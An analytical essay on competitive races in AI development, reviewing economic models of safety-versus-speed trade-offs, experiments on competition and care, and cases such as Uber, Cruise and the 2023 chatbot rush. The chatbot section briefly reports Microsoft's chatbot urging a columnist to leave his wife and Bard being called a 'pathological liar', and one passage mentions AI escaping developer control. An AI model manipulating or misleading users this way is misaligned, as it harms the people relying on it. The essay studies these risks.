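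It is also too early to call any lead in this market lasting. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even an unbroken lead would be only four years old. The typical pioneer in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories kept its lead for five years.

Whether users stay when a rival assistant is clearly better or cheaper is a better test of first-mover advantage than market share alone. A pioneer starts with the whole market and can only lose share as rivals enter, so its share can fall even if being first helped. It may also keep a large share simply because people prefer its product.

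Users of an assistant have less reason to stay than users of a social network, because they gain little when their friends use the same one. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends mostly on the data loop and on switching costs. Choi and colleagues expect switching costs to grow as assistants adapt to people's habits and become part of their work. Someone whose assistant has adapted to how she writes to each client would have to train a new one from scratch. If she could take that history with her, she would avoid most of that work.

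The value of an early lead also depends heavily on whether customers keep wanting the best model. In May 2026, CNAS found significant uncertainty about how much of the market would go to "good enough" AI that many suppliers can offer. If most customers are happy with that, an early lead will be worth much less to the model's developer, though the leader might still keep its users through its app or its contracts with employers.

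### First, largest and richest

The first firm in a market may not become the largest, and the largest may not be the most profitable. Remington Rand made the first sale of a mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM, which made its first in 1953, dominated the market by 1955. RCA was the first to sell color televisions and still had the largest share decades later, but its owner by then, General Electric, sold the business because it didn't make enough money.

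Profit is a better measure than market share of whether being early pays, and pioneers look worse by it. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that being first reduced long-term profits on average. Golder and Tellis had measured only market share and acknowledged that some failed pioneers may have made good money before they disappeared.

Money matters most in a firm's choice of when to enter a market. Lieberman reports that strategists often advise established firms to let others go first and then follow quickly, because they already have the factories, sales staff and brand to expand fast. Start-ups lack these, so pioneering may be their best chance. Google and OpenAI roughly fit this pattern in 2022. Small firms therefore face the most pressure to be first, while large ones can more easily wait.

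The first premise of the argument about platforms was that an early position is worth far more than a late one. This premise is weak if "early" means first, and stronger if it means being among the leaders when a market takes off. The successful followers in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories arrived years after the pioneer, and a month of extra testing looks small by comparison. AI markets may move faster, but a company that cuts a month of testing to beat a rival by a week is relying on the weaker version of the premise.

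### Why firms hurry anyway

Firms may still race when the advantage is small, partly because a small chance of a large prize can be worth the cost. Suppose pioneering a market costs 80 and gives an 11% chance of winning 1,000. The expected prize is 110, so the attempt pays on average even though about nine in ten pioneers lose. Golder and Tellis gave this as the likely reason that firms rush.

Another reason is that managers hear winners describe how they got there first, but don't hear from the pioneers that failed. Lieberman says that first movers generally "don't do well" but disappear from view. A manager who has heard of Pampers but not of Chux, an earlier disposable diaper, will overestimate what being first is worth.

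David pointed out that a system can win merely because people expect it to. If developers think headset A will dominate, they write apps for it, and those apps then make it dominate. A company may therefore rush out a half-tested product to look like the winner, even if the early sales are worth little.

Fear of being left out can have a similar effect on companies. In 2023 Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described a mood of "I need to be in generative AI for generative AI's sake". Choi and colleagues show that such fear can sustain a race in which each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. A race like this can start as soon as a firm thinks its rival is likely to rush, even if the rival has no such plan.

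## Formal models of how racing affects safety

In the headset example, two companies chose once between testing and not testing, and both knew all the numbers. Real developers can reduce their precautions gradually, learn from a rival's mistakes and misjudge how far ahead the rival is. Four published models of AI development include some of these complications.

The argument about platforms rests partly on the premises that care lowers a firm's chance of getting an early position and that firms cut care when they expect rivals to do the same. All four models assume some version of the first premise and derive the conditions under which the second follows. They can therefore show how strong the pressure to cut care would be under given conditions, but not whether care slows real firms down.

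### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

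A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's hostility to its rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In one example, two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) with *µ* = 1 compete, and neither knows how able either team is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is now riskier in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The team benefits overall, and its rival has the same incentive. Both teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

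The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each team can expect 0.25, half of what it would have got if both had stayed completely safe, so this is a race to the bottom in the strict sense. With *n* teams, the general result is

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A third team raises the chance of disaster in the example from 50% to 67%, and five teams raise it to 80%. If ability counts for more, so that *µ* is 1.5, the chance falls to 25%, because a team gains less by skimping. Halving the hostility removes the risk altogether.

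Firms might reduce hostility in this sense by sharing profits. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes, so a firm loses less when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to a model of a race and finds that firms then develop AI more safely.

The most surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1.

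| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hostility (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close contests. Suppose one fully hostile team leads another by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.4, and would prefer that to losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1. A leader that is far ahead can choose a higher safety level and still win.

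What teams know can also reverse the effect of adding more teams. If each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that even the slightest lead guarantees victory in the model. When they let luck affect who wins, teams gained less by skimping on safety, and public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge because teams that found themselves far apart competed less, which outweighed the danger from close contests. The warning against sharing information therefore applies mainly to races decided by tiny leads. They also questioned the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. When they let the loser's precautions matter too, the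 race usually became more dangerous, partly because each side relied on the other's efforts.

### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a new AI system, which they can release now or test privately and perhaps release later. A system is unsafe with probability *λ*, and an unsafe system will cause a catastrophe that costs the firm *L*. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A private test catches an unsafe system with probability *β*. The two systems may share flaws, and *ρ* measures how closely their risks match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share *k* of the later market, where *k* is more than half.

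Suppose a safe system earns a monopolist 100 in each of two periods, and a catastrophe costs 100. Suppose also that *λ* is 55%, the test catches every flaw, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the first firm keeps 80% of the market.

If both firms wait, there is a 45% chance that their systems pass and they split 100, so each can expect 22.5. If both release now, they can expect to lose 10 between them in the first period (45% of 100 minus 55% of 100), so each can expect 22.5 − 5 = 17.5. A firm that releases alone bears the whole loss but keeps 80% of the later market, so it can expect 36 − 10 = 26, while its rival can expect 9. Each firm therefore does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each can expect 17.5 instead of the 22.5 it could expect if both waited.

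If being first secures only 65% of the market, a firm that releases while its rival waits can expect 19.25, less than the 22.5 it gets if both wait. But if its rival releases now, it gets 17.5 by also releasing and only 15.75 by waiting. Each firm will therefore wait if it trusts the other to wait, and rush for fear of missing out if it doesn't. In this example, such a race can happen when the first firm's share is between about 61% and 72%. Both firms always rush above that range and always wait below it.

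Competition can also make firms too slow. If private tests miss many flaws and the two firms' systems are similar, a rival's release is the best test available, and watching it is free. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even though both would earn more on average by releasing early and learning from the result.

Which problem can arise depends largely on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. With the first firm keeping 80% of the market and a catastrophe costing as much as a safe system earns in a period, there are three regimes:

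- **Race to the bottom:** if *λ* is between 50% and about 62%, firms may release too early.
- **Too little entry:** between about 62% and 73%, they may hold back too much, although fear of missing out can still start a race.
- **No distortion:** above about 73%, neither firm releases early, and they would make the same choice if they cooperated.

Within the first two ranges, the outcome also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are. Where racing is the problem, similar systems make a race more likely because there is a greater chance that both prove safe and have to share the market, which makes a head start more valuable.

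The three regimes compare competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit, which may not be what the public wants. If a catastrophe would do enough harm and both periods matter equally, society does best when no firm releases early. In that case, "too little entry" is too little only for the firms' joint profit.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a firm should pay for. If *D* is the total harm to society and customers gain *C* for every 1 of the firm's profit, the firm's interests match society's when

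*L* = *D* ÷ (1 + *C*)

For example, if customers gain 2 for every 1 of profit and a catastrophe causes 300 of harm, the firm should pay 100. It receives a third of the benefit from a safe system, so it should bear a third of the harm from an unsafe one. If it had to pay all 300, it would hold back some systems worth releasing, because it would count all of the harm but not its customers' gains.

This condition works for a single firm, or for two that decide together, but it doesn't stop competing firms from racing. The firms in the example still rush even though they already face a liability of 100, which is the right amount if the harm is 300 and customers gain 2 for every 1 of profit. A liability above about 131 would make both wait, but could make them too cautious when tests are less reliable.

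Choi and colleagues therefore recommend a second step, in which governments could shrink the first-mover advantage by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and encourage more varied technology by giving academics access to computing power. These aims may conflict, since firms that all adapt the same open model will share its flaws. Where neither approach is enough, Choi and colleagues suggest regulating releases directly according to their risk, as the EU's AI Act does.

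The model has two important gaps. In the model, firms choose when to release a system but not how much to spend on safety, and they can always withdraw a dangerous system before it does further damage. The model therefore fits a faulty product better than an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

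To see why, suppose an industry spends 50 on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. With two firms, each spends 25. If one of them moves 1 from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 51%. With five firms, each spends 10, and the same move raises a firm's chance from 20% to 21.6%. A firm with a smaller share gains more because its rivals have a larger share for it to take. It also has less reason to spend on safety if only the winner's precautions matter, because it will probably lose. A firm with no rivals can't improve its chance of winning, which is already 100%.

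Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, AGI is worth building on average.

This can be rational if a catastrophe hurts the losers too. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, whoever builds it. The winner gains 100 if all goes well, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. The winner can expect 40 − 60 = −20, and a loser can expect −60. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would rather win. As Dziuda put it in a UChicago Harris article (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

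A worse catastrophe wouldn't change this choice. If it lowered every firm's payoff by 200, the winner could expect −80 and a loser −120, so winning would still be better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when firms deploy AGI and also finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter them, because it lowers every firm's payoff equally. If a firm believes that its AGI would be safer than a rival's, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to win.

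Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting firms' computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public AGI project, can help in some circumstances. A firm's binding promise to go slower can also help, because rivals slow down in response.

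### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed of competing labs with the speed they would choose under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

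Racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, they spend 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

To explain the gap, Gan works out how much safer another month of delay must make the labs before they accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the risk in each month. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers *H* by at least *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

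*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market's main prize, and *π* is that prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. The first term is 0.75%, three times the cost of waiting, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second term, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 7.5%. A racing lab therefore demands a reduction of about 8.3%, or 33 times what the labs would demand under a common rule.

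The share of the extra danger that the contest accounts for depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take much bigger risks for the same prize. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average share falls to 44%.

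These inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend 50% on capability research, and chose the value of *κ* that produces this share. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months is a result. The model also cannot test whether real labs hurry because of the contest, since *κ* has to account for any speed that the other forces don't explain.

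The result also depends on delay making AI safer. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a race leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level. Without this learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and Gan's labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

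One lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, because the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals hadn't slowed.

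Gan's result is less encouraging than what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, though the two models don't contradict each other. In both, rivals can respond to restraint by slowing down, but in Gan's model they do so only weakly. Gan also shows that a small act of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

Requiring more safety work has a limited effect for a similar reason. When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If a common rule also covers capability research, the chance falls to 4%. He therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

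Labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

The public might prefer a shorter or longer delay than 69 months, because Gan leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which would favor going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, which would favor more caution. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

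### The models compared

| Model | What firms choose | What drives the race | What would slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Hostility, and small leads that decide who wins | Less hostility, usually fewer teams |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether to release now or test first | The first firm's larger market share, similar risks, fear of missing out | A smaller first-mover advantage, more varied technology, rules on release |
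| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Many firms competing to be first | Mergers, binding promises, a cautious public project |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on capability research | A prize for arriving early, and danger that falls partly on rivals | A common limit on research, or immediate publication of all findings |

Most of these remedies require firms to cooperate, merge, or give up an advantage over their rivals. Competition authorities normally try to prevent rivals from cooperating or merging. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

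### Does safety slow a firm down?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier", citing an unpublished paper from 2022. The four models have a similar trade-off built in. In each, safety lowers a team's score, delays a release or uses money and computing power that could have gone into speed.

That is plausible for a final month of testing, which does nothing to speed up a launch, but less plausible for work that makes a system both safer and more useful. For example, an assistant that reliably follows instructions is less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake, and it is also easier to sell. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which investments in safety and research complement each other.

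The result depends heavily on the size of the trade-off between safety and score. If each unit of safety in the two-team example lowered a team's score by only half as much, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain half a percentage point in its chance of winning instead of a full point. Both teams would then choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero. So the third premise holds only if taking care is a large disadvantage compared with the other things that decide who wins.

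### Do customers reward safety?

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no customers, and in Gan's model customers bring the labs no income. In both, a lab's only reason to be careful is that it might cause a catastrophe. If customers preferred careful developers, that preference would offset some of the speed labs lose by being careful, with the same effect as if safety slowed them down less.

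Choi and colleagues come closest to including a customer preference for safety. In their model, the first firm's product stays on the market in the second period only if it has proved safe, so they suggest that the firm's larger market share may partly be a premium for proven safety. But this reward encourages firms to release early, because test results stay private and only a release can prove that a product is safe. Customers who value safety may therefore make a race worse unless they can see good evidence of safety before the launch, such as a trustworthy outside test.

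### Do firms know where their rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues examined what teams know about each other's ability, but a lab that wants to slow down also needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down. In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it, so no lab has to find this out.

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement is hard to get.

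In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance adds to the danger of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends before the technology passes a certain level. At that level, a firm left alone in the race would rather stop than extend its lead. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the other firm to stop too.

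If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, neither may want to stop first, because it would fall behind while the other continued. The firms may then race until a disaster happens. If detection is quick enough, they always stop eventually, but they go somewhat too far while each waits for the other to stop.

Distrust can have the same effect as slow detection. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough never to stop, both race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help then, because a firm that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for confirmation before stopping itself.

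## Evidence on whether competition makes firms less careful

The models of racing assume that a firm gains by cutting care. To test whether competition leads people and businesses to take less care, researchers have run games with paid volunteers and compared businesses that face many rivals with those that face few. Most of these studies find that competition reduces care, but the effect ranges from barely measurable to very large.

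### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) modelled the AI race as a game between pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved the company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

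Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected people's taste for gambling, measured separately, to predict their choices. But players behaved almost identically under the two caps, and their taste for gambling made no clear difference. Behavior differed under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later. Most of their analysis points to more Unsafe play there, as one would expect, although one caption states the reverse.

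The size of the prize may explain why the higher caps made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with about 110 points. Even under the 90% cap, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player's expected score is still about 99 points. Choosing Unsafe once therefore raises a player's expected score under every cap, as long as the rival always chooses Safe.

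After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. These findings are exploratory, and they don't prove that a rival's last move caused a player's next one, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

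The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require some players to develop the technology alone. A setback also couldn't hurt anyone outside the game.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play.

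The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, and adding rivals did not consistently make the models more reckless. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk.

The models probably did not understand the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. These results are a poor guide to what companies would do, though they may matter to a company that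 lets such models make decisions.

### Forty-five experiments on moral behavior

Other experiments do compare people who compete with people who don't. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports on 45 online experiments with 18,123 participants in total, each designed by a different research team to test whether competition affects moral behavior. In one, participants earned 10p for every puzzle they said they had solved, so they could cheat. Some could also earn a 70p bonus by reporting more solved puzzles than another participant. In another, some people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

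On average, competition made behavior worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If we picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Results varied across the designs more than chance alone would explain. By the study's strictest standard, competition made behavior worse in four designs and better in one. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

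Many of the designs also don't test a race to the bottom, in which a firm gains on its rivals by taking less care. In 19 of them, behaving badly did not help anyone win. The results were not clearly different in the 26 designs where it did, but a comparison between so few designs could easily miss a difference. The participants were also competing with strangers for small sums, while a company may be competing for its survival.

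### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists have more at stake, because much of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a field with unusually good records. Scientists deposit each structure in a public database, which records the dates of the work and a score for how well the structure fits the experimental data.

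Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other on proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than on those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the structures of the higher-ranked proteins more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

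Promising proteins might be harder to work on, but controlling for difficulty barely changed the result. For a better check, Hill and Stein looked at some government-funded groups that had the job of filling gaps in the database and cared less about publishing first. About 20% of these groups' structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. Quality fell less on these groups' promising proteins than on other scientists', which difficulty alone would not explain. In a separate survey, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists expected on a project. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

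Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The reward for coming first was fairly modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same two economists found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If the winner gets 100 citations and the loser gets 79, the winner has 56% of the total. That share would not have led the two headset makers to skip testing, because they bore the losses from their own failures and needed more than 62%. But a scientist loses little by publishing a blurry structure, because another team has to redo the work. Even a small advantage can therefore make rushing worthwhile.

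### Garages and smog checks

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. Since garages can't compete on price, they compete partly on test results. Drivers want to pass, and those who fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by only about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. The researchers estimated that each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

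The effect is small, but it appears where cheating is most likely. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. At other garages, competition made tests more lenient for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to fake, but had little effect on newer cars. Garages in their first year of testing responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. About three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they badly needed customers. The pressure to be less careful was therefore greatest on the weakest firms.

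The effect may look small because most of these garages already faced plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the areas had only one. When a new firm entered, the chance of passing at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the smog check alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars. The increase began at least six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because the existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. The increase was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival. In Santiago, which already had several competing firms, the method that Bennett and colleagues had used in New York showed almost no effect.

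Air pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a new firm entered. That is a large effect, and an earlier study in California found that repairs after failed smog checks made no measurable difference to air quality.

Stations also became more lenient in their safety checks, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about bad brakes from an inspection even if the car passes, and then repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to fix bad brakes, which put them in danger, than a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people. Accidents have many causes, though, so the researchers could have missed a small increase.

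The April 2026 version of the study concluded that only a monopoly in each area could solve the problem. A later version says more cautiously that a monopoly is effective. But these monopolies are unusual because the Chilean government sets their prices, checks on them every week and can take away their right to operate.

### Carelessness without rivals

Firms that face neither competitors nor close regulation may be careless too. In *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025) argue that dominant platforms spend too little on safety because their users have nowhere else to go. Safety on a social network often depends on people, such as moderators and fact-checkers, so improving it is expensive. They write that if Coca-Cola announced it had fired its product testers, customers would switch to Pepsi. Meta had less reason to fear losing users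 when it announced in January 2025 that it was ending third-party fact-checking, and Mark Zuckerberg admitted that there would be more "bad stuff" on its platforms. Meta said the change would allow more speech and reduce mistakes, but O'Grady and Scott Morton think the company wanted to please the incoming US administration.

O'Grady and Scott Morton make a legal and economic argument, and do not measure how much more a platform would spend on safety if it had strong rivals. They note that users find safety hard to judge. A rival might therefore not win many users by offering more of it. One of their examples, Elon Musk's decision to cut three quarters of Twitter's content moderators, fits the argument poorly because Twitter was competing with much larger social networks.

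Rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues estimate that collusion between carmakers over emissions controls cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion.

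Competition pushes firms to give customers what they want and can see, which is why monopoly improved smog checks in Chile but makes social networks worse. Drivers want an easy smog check, so a station with a rival offers one. Social network users probably want less fraud and abuse, but a platform without a strong rival can keep its users without reducing either.

### Self-driving cars

Companies developing self-driving cars also raced each other, but their failures were sudden and public. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who later ran Uber's self-driving program, told Uber's chief executive that they should take every shortcut they could find. The message became public through a lawsuit against Uber by Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

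In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety procedures. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Uber sold its self-driving program in 2020.

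Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was expanding quickly in San Francisco in October 2023 when one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

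Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

Waymo, the more cautious firm, did better, but caution may not be the main reason. It also started early and had a very rich parent company. General Motors might have given up on robotaxis even without the accident. Waymo has had safety problems too, and recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

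The cases show that a company can lose far more from one visible failure than it saves by hurrying. Cruise lost the right to run driverless cars in California within weeks of such a failure. But this penalty came after its cars and Uber's had already hit people. The prospect of a penalty makes a firm careful only if the firm expects to fail, and a company that is confident in its software may not expect to.

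### The chatbot rush of 2022 and 2023

Google responded to ChatGPT on 6 February 2023 by announcing its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft unveiled one for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's chatbot urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft responded within days by limiting the length of conversations.

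That April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the company's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone and that senior managers had approved a limited, experimental release.

Rivalry was very probably a cause of the rush to release chatbots. Google already had the technology but released it only after ChatGPT appeared, and Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". But even during the rush, OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

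### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, when they had once had months. The newspaper linked the change to competition with other developers. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both explanations could be true, because a company that wants to release sooner can also save time by automating tests. The shorter testing period alone doesn't show how much care was lost.

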